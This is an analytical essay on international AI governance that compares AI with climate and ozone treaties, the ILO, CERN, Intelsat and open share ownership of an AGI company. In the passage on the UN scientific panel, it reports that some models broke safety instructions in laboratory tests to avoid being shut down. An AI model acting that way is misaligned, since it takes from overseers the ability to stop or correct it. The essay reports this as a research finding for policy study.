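This argument is too optimistic about cooperation on climate change. Carbon dioxide has been accumulating for generations, and countries still pledge smaller cuts than their own targets require. The argument may also be too pessimistic about AI, because developers have already competed over many generations of models without any of them gaining a permanent lead.

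Technological progress tends to make coordination easier on climate change and harder on AI. Cheaper clean energy reduces the cost of cutting emissions, and in the ten-country example the dilemma ends once that cost is low enough. More capable AI makes the rewards of racing look larger.

The best reply to the post's argument is in the post itself, which says that a company racing alone may not get the payoff it expects. In the two-company race, each company got 3 if both were careful, and a company that raced alone got 4. Suppose it gets the 4 only if it keeps control of its model, and gets 0 if it loses control, which happens with probability p. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 3 when p is above 25 per cent. A developer that puts the risk at 40 per cent would rather stay careful as long as its rival does, while one that puts it at 10 per cent would race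 because it expects 3.6.

Evidence of danger could therefore change developers' behaviour even without a treaty, if they believe it. But fear may not be enough, since players in the online race experiment were no more careful at the highest risk level than at the middle one.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* tries to measure the overall difference with a "Tragedy Index", which rates transformative AI as orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons. The scores depend on the author's judgment of how severe each obstacle is, so the exact gap means little.

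### Is AI safety a global public good?

Despite these differences, Blomquist and colleagues think the idea of a global public good is useful for thinking about AI. Protection from a worldwide disaster would benefit every country, whoever paid for it, so markets will tend to supply too little of it. That gives governments a reason to pay for some of it and to cooperate. A powerful country might also protect others while pursuing its own interests, much as the very large country would cut emissions on its own.

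But some of what produces safety is not a public good. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and whoever has them can keep others from using them. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. A better way to see inside a model could help an overseer detect deception, but could also help an engineer build a stronger model. A country can share a solar panel design without helping a rival pollute, but sharing safety research might help a rival win the AI race. Test procedures, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms are easier to share.

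Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility may leave the leading developers and their governments less accountable than they should be. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will keep them from benefiting from AI, as many feared that limits on emissions would keep them from industrialising. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which some countries are expected to do more than others. For AI, the few countries with frontier developers would presumably have the heaviest duties.

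The two views are compatible, because safety from an AI disaster can be a public good even if the race to build AI offers a private prize. The comparison with climate change explains why developers and countries invest too little in safety, but it understates how much they may hope to gain by cheating.

### Cooperation among states or among sectors?

All the players in the ten-country example are states. If the ten governments signed a treaty that fined any country more than 0.7 for failing to cut, and they could collect the fine, they would solve the problem without giving any company, university or campaign group a vote.

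Much as with climate change, the fact that countries can free ride on one another over AI is a reason for multilateral governance, but doesn't by itself show that states should share power with other sectors. The type of public good doesn't settle who should decide either. A best-shot problem might need only one generous government or company. A weakest-link problem needs every developer to meet a minimum standard, which favours whoever can compel the least willing developers, usually a state.

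States could also change each other's incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest restricting trade with countries that stay out of a treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer, or using technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them. They credit such standards with limiting the oil that tankers released into the sea. If the largest markets admitted only AI models that had passed a common test, most developers would want to pass it. Companies and researchers would probably help write the test, but governments would decide whether to require it.

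States have more reason to involve other sectors in monitoring AI than in monitoring greenhouse gas emissions. An official can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, but needs help from the developer or a skilled outside evaluator to find out what an unreleased model can do. It's unclear how far states could rely on that help. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found broad agreement in papers on racing that competition undermines safety. The main disagreement was over whether cooperation between developers and states could be made credible and enforceable.

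The rewards of leading in AI are a further reason to involve people outside government. A state that expects to benefit from its developers' lead may help them hide a broken promise from other countries. Its inspectors would then be unreliable, and foreign governments might learn the truth only from an employee, an independent evaluator or a journalist.

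## What climate institutions achieved, and what carries over to AI

In four decades of trying to protect the atmosphere together, governments have almost stopped production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but global greenhouse gas emissions were about as high in 2025 as they have ever been.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation. The spray-can industry fought back, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues,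 2018) also describes companies that broke with the industry. SC Johnson, for example, sold CFC-free sprays and advertised against its rivals' products. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol.

The Protocol limits quantities that officials can count. It first covered only CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Governments capped how much each country could produce and consume, and lowered the caps over time. A country's consumption is its production plus its imports minus its exports. Officials weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. Officials also had few producers to watch. In the late 1970s DuPont alone had a quarter of the CFC market, according to the environmental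 news site Dialogue Earth.

Members also stopped trading these chemicals, and products that used them, with countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 1, and this trade is worth 0.5 with each of nine other countries. If the country stays out, it loses its trade with members, and if it joins, it loses its trade with non-members. When three of the nine have joined, staying out costs 1.5 and joining costs 4 (1 for giving up CFCs and 3 in lost trade), so the country stays out. When six have joined, staying out costs 3 and joining costs 2.5, so it joins. The real treaty had a head start because nearly all the main producers and users signed it at the beginning.

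Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and didn't want to pay to repair it. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later listed this fund among the treaty's main innovations.

The treaty also used experts in a new way. It requires members to review their controls at least every four years and to convene panels of experts beforehand, under a clause reproduced in a United Nations summary of the early assessments. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the first four panels in 1988. They included people from industry, who knew how quickly a factory could change its equipment, and published their findings without political censorship. By July 1989, 110 experts from 22 countries had written the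 report on technology, according to UNEP (1989).

The Protocol has ended 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and by 2009 every country had ratified it. Andersen helped chair the technology panel and a co-author of the paper ran the treaty's secretariat. They may therefore be generous about how well these bodies worked, but few environmental treaties have a comparable record.

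It helped that companies could make money from substitutes for CFCs. DuPont identified one in 1976 and applied for more than 20 patents on substitutes around the time of the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 a team assembled by the US government estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for less than $2 a kilogram. A household refrigerator needs well under a kilogram of refrigerant, so customers would hardly notice the difference.

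Outsiders can also check the results by sampling the air, which can reveal emissions from a factory that a government wants to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising even though production should have ended, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The Montreal Protocol is an example of multilateral governance, because states made all the binding decisions. Scientists found the danger, campaigners and a few companies created pressure to act, and engineers told governments what was feasible. This is good evidence that governments need help identifying risks and remedies, and also evidence that they can take that help without giving anyone else a vote.

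### Kyoto's binding targets

Greenhouse gases come from nearly every part of an economy and have proved much harder to limit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for industrialised countries, which had to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average by 2008–12. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) compared each country's target with its emissions in 2005. The table gives some of the results, measured from a base year, usually 1990, and excluding forests and land use.

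| Country | Target | Change by 2005 | Percentage points above or below target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 above |
| Spain | +15% | +53.3% | 38.3 above |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 above |
| United States | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 above |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −14.8% | 2.3 below |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | 28.7 below |

The United States never ratified the treaty, Canada withdrew in 2011, and China and India had no targets. Spain could miss its own target without penalty as long as the European Union's older members met their joint target. Russia's emissions had fallen mostly because its economy collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, and it could sell its unused allowance to other countries. A buyer would then meet its target without anyone having acted to cut emissions.

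Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract countries, make them comply and require large cuts, all at once. Kyoto did none of these, and improving one could make another worse. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests before they would join, so the treaty kept both countries but achieved less.

Barrett contrasts Kyoto with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization found that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as Florida's citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat was believable, and membership of the organisation was too valuable for the United States to consider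 leaving. Kyoto's members could make no similar threat and had nothing as valuable to withhold.

Adding trade restrictions to Kyoto would have been difficult. Two identical products from the same country can cause very different emissions, depending on where the factory gets its electricity, so a customs officer can't tell which one should be taxed more. Barrett instead recommended separate agreements for particular gases and industries, so that the rest wouldn't delay the parts that were easy to enforce.

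### Paris and its pledges

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, submits a new pledge every five years and takes part in a joint review of progress. Countries face no penalty for missing a pledge. Nearly every country joined, although the United States has since withdrawn.

When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming this century was 3 to 3.5°C, according to the Vietnamese magazine Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's latest assessment, from October 2026, projects 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their longer-term net-zero targets. The agreement's goal was to stay well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP concluded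 the world can no longer avoid substantially exceeding 1.5°C, at least for some decades.

To keep that overshoot as small as possible, the world would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The pledges add up to 11 to 15 per cent, a quarter to a third of that. The gap between pledges and actual policies seems to have narrowed, mostly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), the outlook was worse than the year before partly because of the American withdrawal and corrections to past emissions.

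It's hard to say how much of the improvement since 2015 is due to the agreement. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) reports UNEP's finding that climate policies have cut emissions in many places and that renewable energy has boomed. But some of that growth would have happened without a treaty, because solar and wind power became the cheapest choice in many places.

### Scientists write, governments approve

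The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, gives these negotiations their scientific basis. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess published research, and other experts and governments comment on their drafts. The full reports run to thousands of pages, so the scientists also write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet and go through the summary line by line until they all agree on the wording. The scientists attend and can reject a change that contradicts the full report.

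After approving a summary, a government has trouble disputing the science in later negotiations. But the approval process also gives every government a chance to weaken the text. In 2014, for example, delegates removed figures showing countries' emissions grouped by income from one summary, because the figures bore on who should pay for cuts.

The process is also slow. The last round of reports took almost eight years. The next joint review under the Paris Agreement is due in 2028, and National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* notes that nobody is sure when the next IPCC report will be ready. The Montreal panels were much faster, partly because they asked narrower questions and didn't need governments to approve each sentence.

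### Acting without waiting for a treaty

In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, argued against waiting for a global agreement. She accepted that no country could stop climate change alone and that the world needed global policies, but she thought cities, regions, companies and households could do a great deal in the meantime.

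The usual theory of collective action predicts that people won't make sacrifices for a common good unless an outside authority forces them. Ostrom had spent her career studying people who shared forests, fisheries and water, and many of them cooperated anyway. In one study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, forests were in better condition where the group regularly checked for rule-breaking and punished it, however well organised the group was otherwise. People cooperate more readily when they can talk to one another and see who is keeping the rules, which is easier in a town than across the world.

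Cutting emissions also brings local benefits. Insulation lowers heating bills, and less traffic means cleaner air. In the ten-country example, a country paid 1 for a cut and gained 0.3 from the better climate. If the same cut also saved it 0.8 in fuel and medical bills, it would gain 1.1 in total, which is more than it paid, so it would have reason to make the cut without a treaty.

Ostrom also argued that people learn more from many small experiments than from a single worldwide policy, which can go badly wrong. The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries meet their targets by paying for emissions cuts in poorer ones. Some manufacturers then produced a greenhouse gas called HFC-23 just to be paid for destroying it. The payments exceeded €4.7 billion, for work that should have cost about €100 million.

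Her evidence that smaller efforts reduce emissions is mixed. In 2008 a utility in Sacramento sent 35,000 randomly selected customers statements comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. After six months, these customers had reduced their use by 2 per cent more than customers who got ordinary bills, a reliable but small effect. A campaign to get cities to control their emissions struggled to convince local politicians that they were partly responsible for a global problem, and analysts who examined some of the claimed achievements doubted them. Large cities also jointly pledged to match or beat the Kyoto targets, but the pledge doesn't show that they cut emissions.

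Pledges by companies and investors are difficult to judge for a similar reason. A company that promises to cut its emissions may have been planning to do so already, so a fair test compares it with similar companies that promised nothing. Good auditors are also scarce. Ostrom cites a review of 93 randomly chosen projects under Kyoto's scheme for paying poorer countries to cut emissions, in which most of the consultants who approved the cuts lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case. And companies can move their emissions to places with weaker rules. Emissions were still near their record in 2025, so voluntary efforts haven't been enough, although emissions might have been higher without them.

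Private efforts also rely on public ones. *Order out of Chaos* (2020) mapped the private rules for managing carbon and found that most of the network was anchored in public rules. This suggests companies and campaigners do more when governments have already provided a common way to count emissions.

Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, examine the same patchwork from the perspective of states. A "regime complex" is a loosely connected set of agreements and institutions, such as the UN climate treaties, the World Bank, the G20 and emissions markets, with no single body in charge. They think governments' interests differ too much for one comprehensive system, and that a looser arrangement can adapt more easily when the science or the politics changes. But the paper's 2010 version warns that scattered institutions can also produce chaos and gridlock. It sets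 six standards: the parts should fit together, hold members accountable, be effective, give clear rules, survive shocks and follow the science. The climate arrangements of the time did poorly on all six.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) predicts that AI governance will develop into a similar web of institutions. That may well be right, but Microsoft would have to follow the rules, so it has some reason to prefer a loose web to a single strong regulator.

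### Thresholds and computing permits for AI

A law could require an AI developer to add safeguards, or to stop, once a model reached a certain level of capability. The Montreal Protocol's caps are the closest precedent, and they worked because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it. AI has no equivalent unit, so thresholds are more useful for deciding which models need a closer look than for deciding which are safe. The Protocol's regular reviews would be easier to copy, although every four years would be much too slow for AI.

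*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article by Christoph for the World Economic Forum, proposes tradable permits for computing. The proposal is based on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Regulators cap total emissions and issue permits, and a company that cuts its emissions cheaply can sell the permits it doesn't need. At first, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by about 47 per cent, though cheaper clean energy must have contributed.

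Under Christoph's plan, a regulator would cap the computing power available for the riskiest training runs. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and developers with better ratings would need fewer permits. Suppose a permit for 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. A developer with a risk multiplier of 0.5 would pay $50 million for a run of that size, and one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200 million. The second developer would save money if it could lower its multiplier to 0.5 by spending less than $150 million on safety work.

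Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme. If cheating saved a developer $200 million and auditors caught one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Money from selling the permits could pay for auditors in countries that can't afford their own.

Christoph argues that computing power is an even better thing to measure than carbon, because cloud companies already meter and bill it. He concedes that computing isn't itself harmful and that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to avoid the rules. The risk multiplier is supposed to correct for the first problem, but danger has no standard unit, so evaluators may disagree about what it should be.

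Trading permits could also make AI more dangerous. When one power station buys another's carbon permits, total emissions stay the same and so does the damage. If one AI developer buys the permits of nine others, total computing stays the same, but that developer can use all of it to train a single model, which could be far more dangerous than ten smaller ones. A permit scheme would therefore need to limit the computing used in any single training run as well as the total, and regulators could impose the limit on single runs without creating a market.

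### Trade clubs and scientific panels for AI

Countries could also form a club that sold advanced chips and AI services only to members with adequate safety rules. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because members controlled most of the market and could recognise the banned goods. AI partly meets these conditions, since a club that included the home countries of the few advanced chipmakers would control most of the chip supply. But nobody can examine a piece of software and tell whether an unsafe model wrote it, the way an inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs.

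The club would also need to include both the United States and China, and to admit countries that adopt its safety rules. American limits on chip exports put pressure on China, but they give it no reason to adopt safety rules, because doing so wouldn't get the limits lifted.

AI developers also have no safe substitute to sell, unlike DuPont. If one of them found a cheap way to make powerful models safe, strict rules would hurt its rivals more than itself, and it might lobby for them. Until then, most developers will probably expect a strict club to hurt their business.

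Scientific assessment is the easiest of these ideas to transfer. It needs qualified experts, access to the evidence and governments that will accept the findings. The *International AI Safety Report* already brings together many AI experts, and a new UN panel gives governments a formal way to receive their advice. Access is the weak point because much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

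The Montreal Protocol's technology panel is probably a better precedent for AI than the IPCC. Its members answered practical questions, such as which uses of CFCs industry could replace and how soon, and people from industry supplied much of the knowledge. An AI panel could ask which tests detect a given danger, or whether a safeguard withstands a determined attack, and publish an answer within months. If governments had to approve every line first, the AI models it assessed might be out of date before the report appeared.

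## Shared institutions between countries

The members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI decide what goes in its reports, without the line-by-line government approval that the IPCC's summaries need. The panel lets scientists inform governments, which then decide what to do. Other international institutions let companies and campaign groups give their views, and a few let people outside government vote or own a share.

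### Two scientific reports

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. According to IT-Online, they came from more than 2,600 candidates, who answered an open call and went through an independent review. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else.

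The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. It found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI, and in laboratory tests some models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, much like the Collingridge dilemma.

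Some of the panel's findings soon went out of date. It cited a study which found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete doubled every four to seven months. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The panel plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports, on subjects such as child safety, which should help a little to keep its findings current.

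The panel's mandate is to assess existing research without telling governments what to do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out probably makes the findings harder for a hostile government to dismiss. Relying on existing research is a bigger handicap than the lack of recommendations, because the panel has no power to demand information that companies keep private.

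The *International AI Safety Report* is older. Governments commissioned it at the first AI summit, in Britain in 2023, and Bengio chairs it too. Independent experts write it, with advice from a panel of government nominees, and AISI provides the secretariat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations either. Tanner and colleagues note that both reports cover biological risks, disruption to jobs and threats to people's autonomy, and that both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Sharing a chair makes this agreement weaker evidence, as does the UN panel's citing of the *International AI Safety Report*.

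### A hearing at the summits

Britain's summit led to others in South Korea, France and India. The series has no charter or permanent staff, so each host chooses the agenda and the guests. A host can therefore move quickly. Britain started the scientific report, and South Korea got companies to promise safety frameworks. But the next host may have other interests, and nobody has the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises.

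Companies and civil society organisations helped prepare for the Paris summit of February 2025. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needed. Britain and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

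Companies sometimes have more direct access to national leaders. At the G7 summit in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with heads of government. The G7 also has a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report on their safety practices. Officials had updated it in May, but the leaders' declarations didn't mention it.

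National AI institutes started a network in 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Its members run joint tests of AI models to learn why different laboratories get different results. This is useful because governments can't rely on each other's tests if those tests measure different things. But the members are public bodies, outside researchers take part by invitation, and the network can't order a developer to hand over a model.

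### The first Global Dialogue

Every UN member could attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of total attendance range from more than 3,000 to more than 4,200. More than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser. It had stayed away from the 2025 launch, although Microsoft and Meta spoke there, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

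Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning the skills, computers and institutions that countries need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Governments probably differed because most of them run countries that use AI built elsewhere, so being left behind is a more immediate worry for them than losing control of a model. The respondents chose to take part, so their views may not represent anyone else's.

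Some of them wanted much more than a conversation. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments", but neither request was met.

The Dialogue's main product was an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw emerging agreement that AI has great promise if countries build the capacity to use it, that the divides between countries persist, that AI must respect human rights and protect children, and that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". The agreement on human rights looks thin. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded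 in international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights in its statement.

The last of the four points is what advocates of multi-stakeholder governance claim, but the co-chairs' endorsement adds little evidence for it, because they were running a forum meant to bring the sectors together and went on to recommend the UN as the place to do it. States also kept the decisions to themselves. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* classes the Dialogue as a discussion forum with a formal role for outsiders. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, where the new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on what to tackle first.

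Companies' role in such meetings is also vague. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) argues that nobody has settled who takes part, why, how governments use what they hear, or what companies must answer for afterwards. It proposes giving each company a defined role and requiring reports that outsiders can check. In its survey of 32 private-sector respondents, the most common view was that stronger mandatory accountability would help both their organisations and the public. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason not to assume that businesses always oppose regulation.

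### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

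Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes its members will sign the compact that November. AISI will publish proposals for international standards beforehand and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham has consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but says that "elected governments" must shape AI's future. So the compact would give companies duties and independent experts a role, but leave the decisions to states alone.

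It could fail for two reasons. First, the United States is in the G20 and may not support it. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Second, the timetable is slow. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in the year before the leaders meet.

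### A vote for workers and employers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives people outside government much more power than any AI forum does, because they vote on its treaties. Each member country can send four voting delegates to the annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government nominates all four, but it has to agree on the employer and worker delegates with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. If a government nominates an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer delegate can speak but not vote.

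A new treaty, or "convention", needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If 150 countries send full delegations and everybody votes, governments have 300 votes, employers 150 and workers 150, so a convention needs 400. Even if every government votes for it, they still need 100 votes from employers or workers. Governments can block a convention by voting together, but employers or workers would need at least 51 delegates from outside their own group to join them.

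After the vote, a government must put the convention before its legislature, normally within a year, but the country doesn't have to ratify it. The United States has ratified 14 of more than 190 conventions. A country that does ratify must report on how it applies the convention, and a trade union or employers' association can complain if it doesn't comply. In serious cases the ILO can set up a commission of inquiry. The ILO can't impose fines, but if a country ignores the commission, it can recommend further action. In 2000 it asked members to review their dealings with Myanmar over forced labour there.

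Sharing votes can also cause deadlock. In 2012, the ILO committee that reviews countries' records examined no individual cases because employers and workers disagreed over whether an ILO convention protects the right to strike.

The ILO has lasted more than a century, which is good evidence that states can share votes with other sectors in a permanent institution. It gives little reason to think that sharing votes would bind a reluctant government. If a similar body for AI adopted a convention that every developer opposed, the convention could still have no force in the United States. The body would also be too slow to decide which tests a new model should pass, since conventions usually take at least two annual conferences. It would be better suited to lasting duties, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Employers and workers also had organisations that could choose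 their ILO delegates. AI developers could choose theirs in the same way, but it's less clear who would choose delegates for everybody else.

### Owning a share

Some proposals would have countries build advanced AI together. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for this. Its member governments pay for it, and each has one vote on its council. Scientists design and run the experiments, but they don't own the laboratory.

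Intelsat, which began in 1964, was closer to a business. It built a worldwide satellite network, and its members expected a return on their investment. A country could invest through a company with private shareholders, as the United States did through Comsat. Voting power mostly followed investment and use, although one chamber gave every country an equal vote.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more companies build artificial general intelligence and sell shares around the world. In the most detailed version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", builds it. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including those the United States considers rivals, could all buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

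All shares would earn the same profit, but they could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders might get some of the 1,000-vote shares. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration, but votes weighted this way could give control to people who own very little of the company. If 900 of every 1,000 shares carried one vote, 90 carried ten and 10 carried 1,000, the owners of the last group would have 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or about 85 per cent, and receive 1 per cent of the profit.

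Shareholders would elect the board, but they wouldn't have the last word. The US government could still set safety standards, ban a product or stop development until the company met certain conditions. It would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Other governments could regulate what the company sold in their countries. Bostrom compares the model with three alternatives run by states:

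| Design | Who owns it | Who controls it | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American "Manhattan Project" | The US government | US officials | Excludes everyone else and concentrates power |
| "CERN for AGI" | Member governments | A council of governments | Slow to set up, expensive for states, hard to keep secure |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Mostly member governments | Members, largely in proportion to investment | Needs a treaty and public money |
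| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, under the host government's laws | Favours the rich, and the host might seize it |

The great advantage of open investment is that it could start immediately, since company law and stock exchanges already exist. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was a step in this direction, although the company's trust can still elect most of its board. Bostrom grants that other countries might see an Intelsat for AGI as more legitimate and might pay the United States less tax on its profits. Having a single company could also end the domestic race and give that company time to pause, but the state would have to suppress its competitors. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company would be better than several.

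Poor people can't buy many shares, and the richest 1 per cent own almost half the world's wealth. Bostrom replies to this objection that an American state project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes, while worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Charities and governments could also buy shares for people who can't afford them.

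The comparison is fair for profits but not for power, because control could be far more concentrated than 0.92 if a few founders held the shares with 1,000 votes. Americans can also vote out their government, while most of AGI Corp's customers and neighbours couldn't vote out its board.

Investors might also doubt the host government's promises, especially since the Pentagon proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments a collective off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key and send regular signals to the data centres, which would shut down if six stopped sending them. Wide ownership is also meant to deter confiscation, because politicians and wealthy people who own shares will oppose it.

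That last protection has a serious drawback. A minister who would lose money if the state seized the company would also lose money if a regulator delayed its next AI model by a year. Ownership would give influential people in many countries a reason to resist strict safety rules, which is close to regulatory capture. Bostrom counts on the government to regulate the company, but this ownership model weakens the government's motive to do so.

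Bostrom accepts that rivals might build their own AGI anyway, and claims only that a share in the profits would make them a little less desperate to win. A shareholder could still lose access to the technology if the United States restricted its export. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

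### One central body or many linked ones

Countries could put these functions in one organisation or divide them among many. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in trade, environmental and security agreements. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than leaving governance divided.

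A central body is slow to set up when many countries must agree on it. In 1947, about 20 countries agreed on tariff cuts within months, but the trade talks that began in 1986 involved more than 120 countries and took over seven years. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She wanted smaller groups of countries to act first (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Once a central body exists, however, it may respond faster to an emergency than a dozen institutions that have to consult one another.

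Many bodies are harder to capture than one, as Abbott and Snidal noted of private schemes, but taking part in them all is expensive. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments met to discuss AI at the G7, the Global Dialogue, two other UN events in Geneva and a conference in Shanghai. Unlike Google, a campaign group with three employees can't send people to all of these meetings.

Governments can also choose the forum that suits them, a practice called forum-shopping. In the 1980s, rich countries thought the UN's intellectual property agency was too weak, so they moved the subject into trade talks and got rules backed by trade sanctions. Forum-shopping can therefore make rules stronger as well as weaker. With AI, forum-shopping is mostly dividing countries into camps. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and none of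 them was Western, according to Tanner and colleagues. Pax Silica has 24 signatories and is mainly about securing supplies of chips and minerals. A government that dislikes one camp's safety standards could turn to the other.

A network of organisations is more resilient than a single one if an organisation fails or loses a major member. The United States, which provided a quarter of the ILO's budget, left in 1977 and stayed out until 1980. If one organisation did all the world's AI testing, a similar departure could stop much of it. But the members of a network could all fail together if they relied on the same few evaluators, or on voluntary access to the same developers' models.

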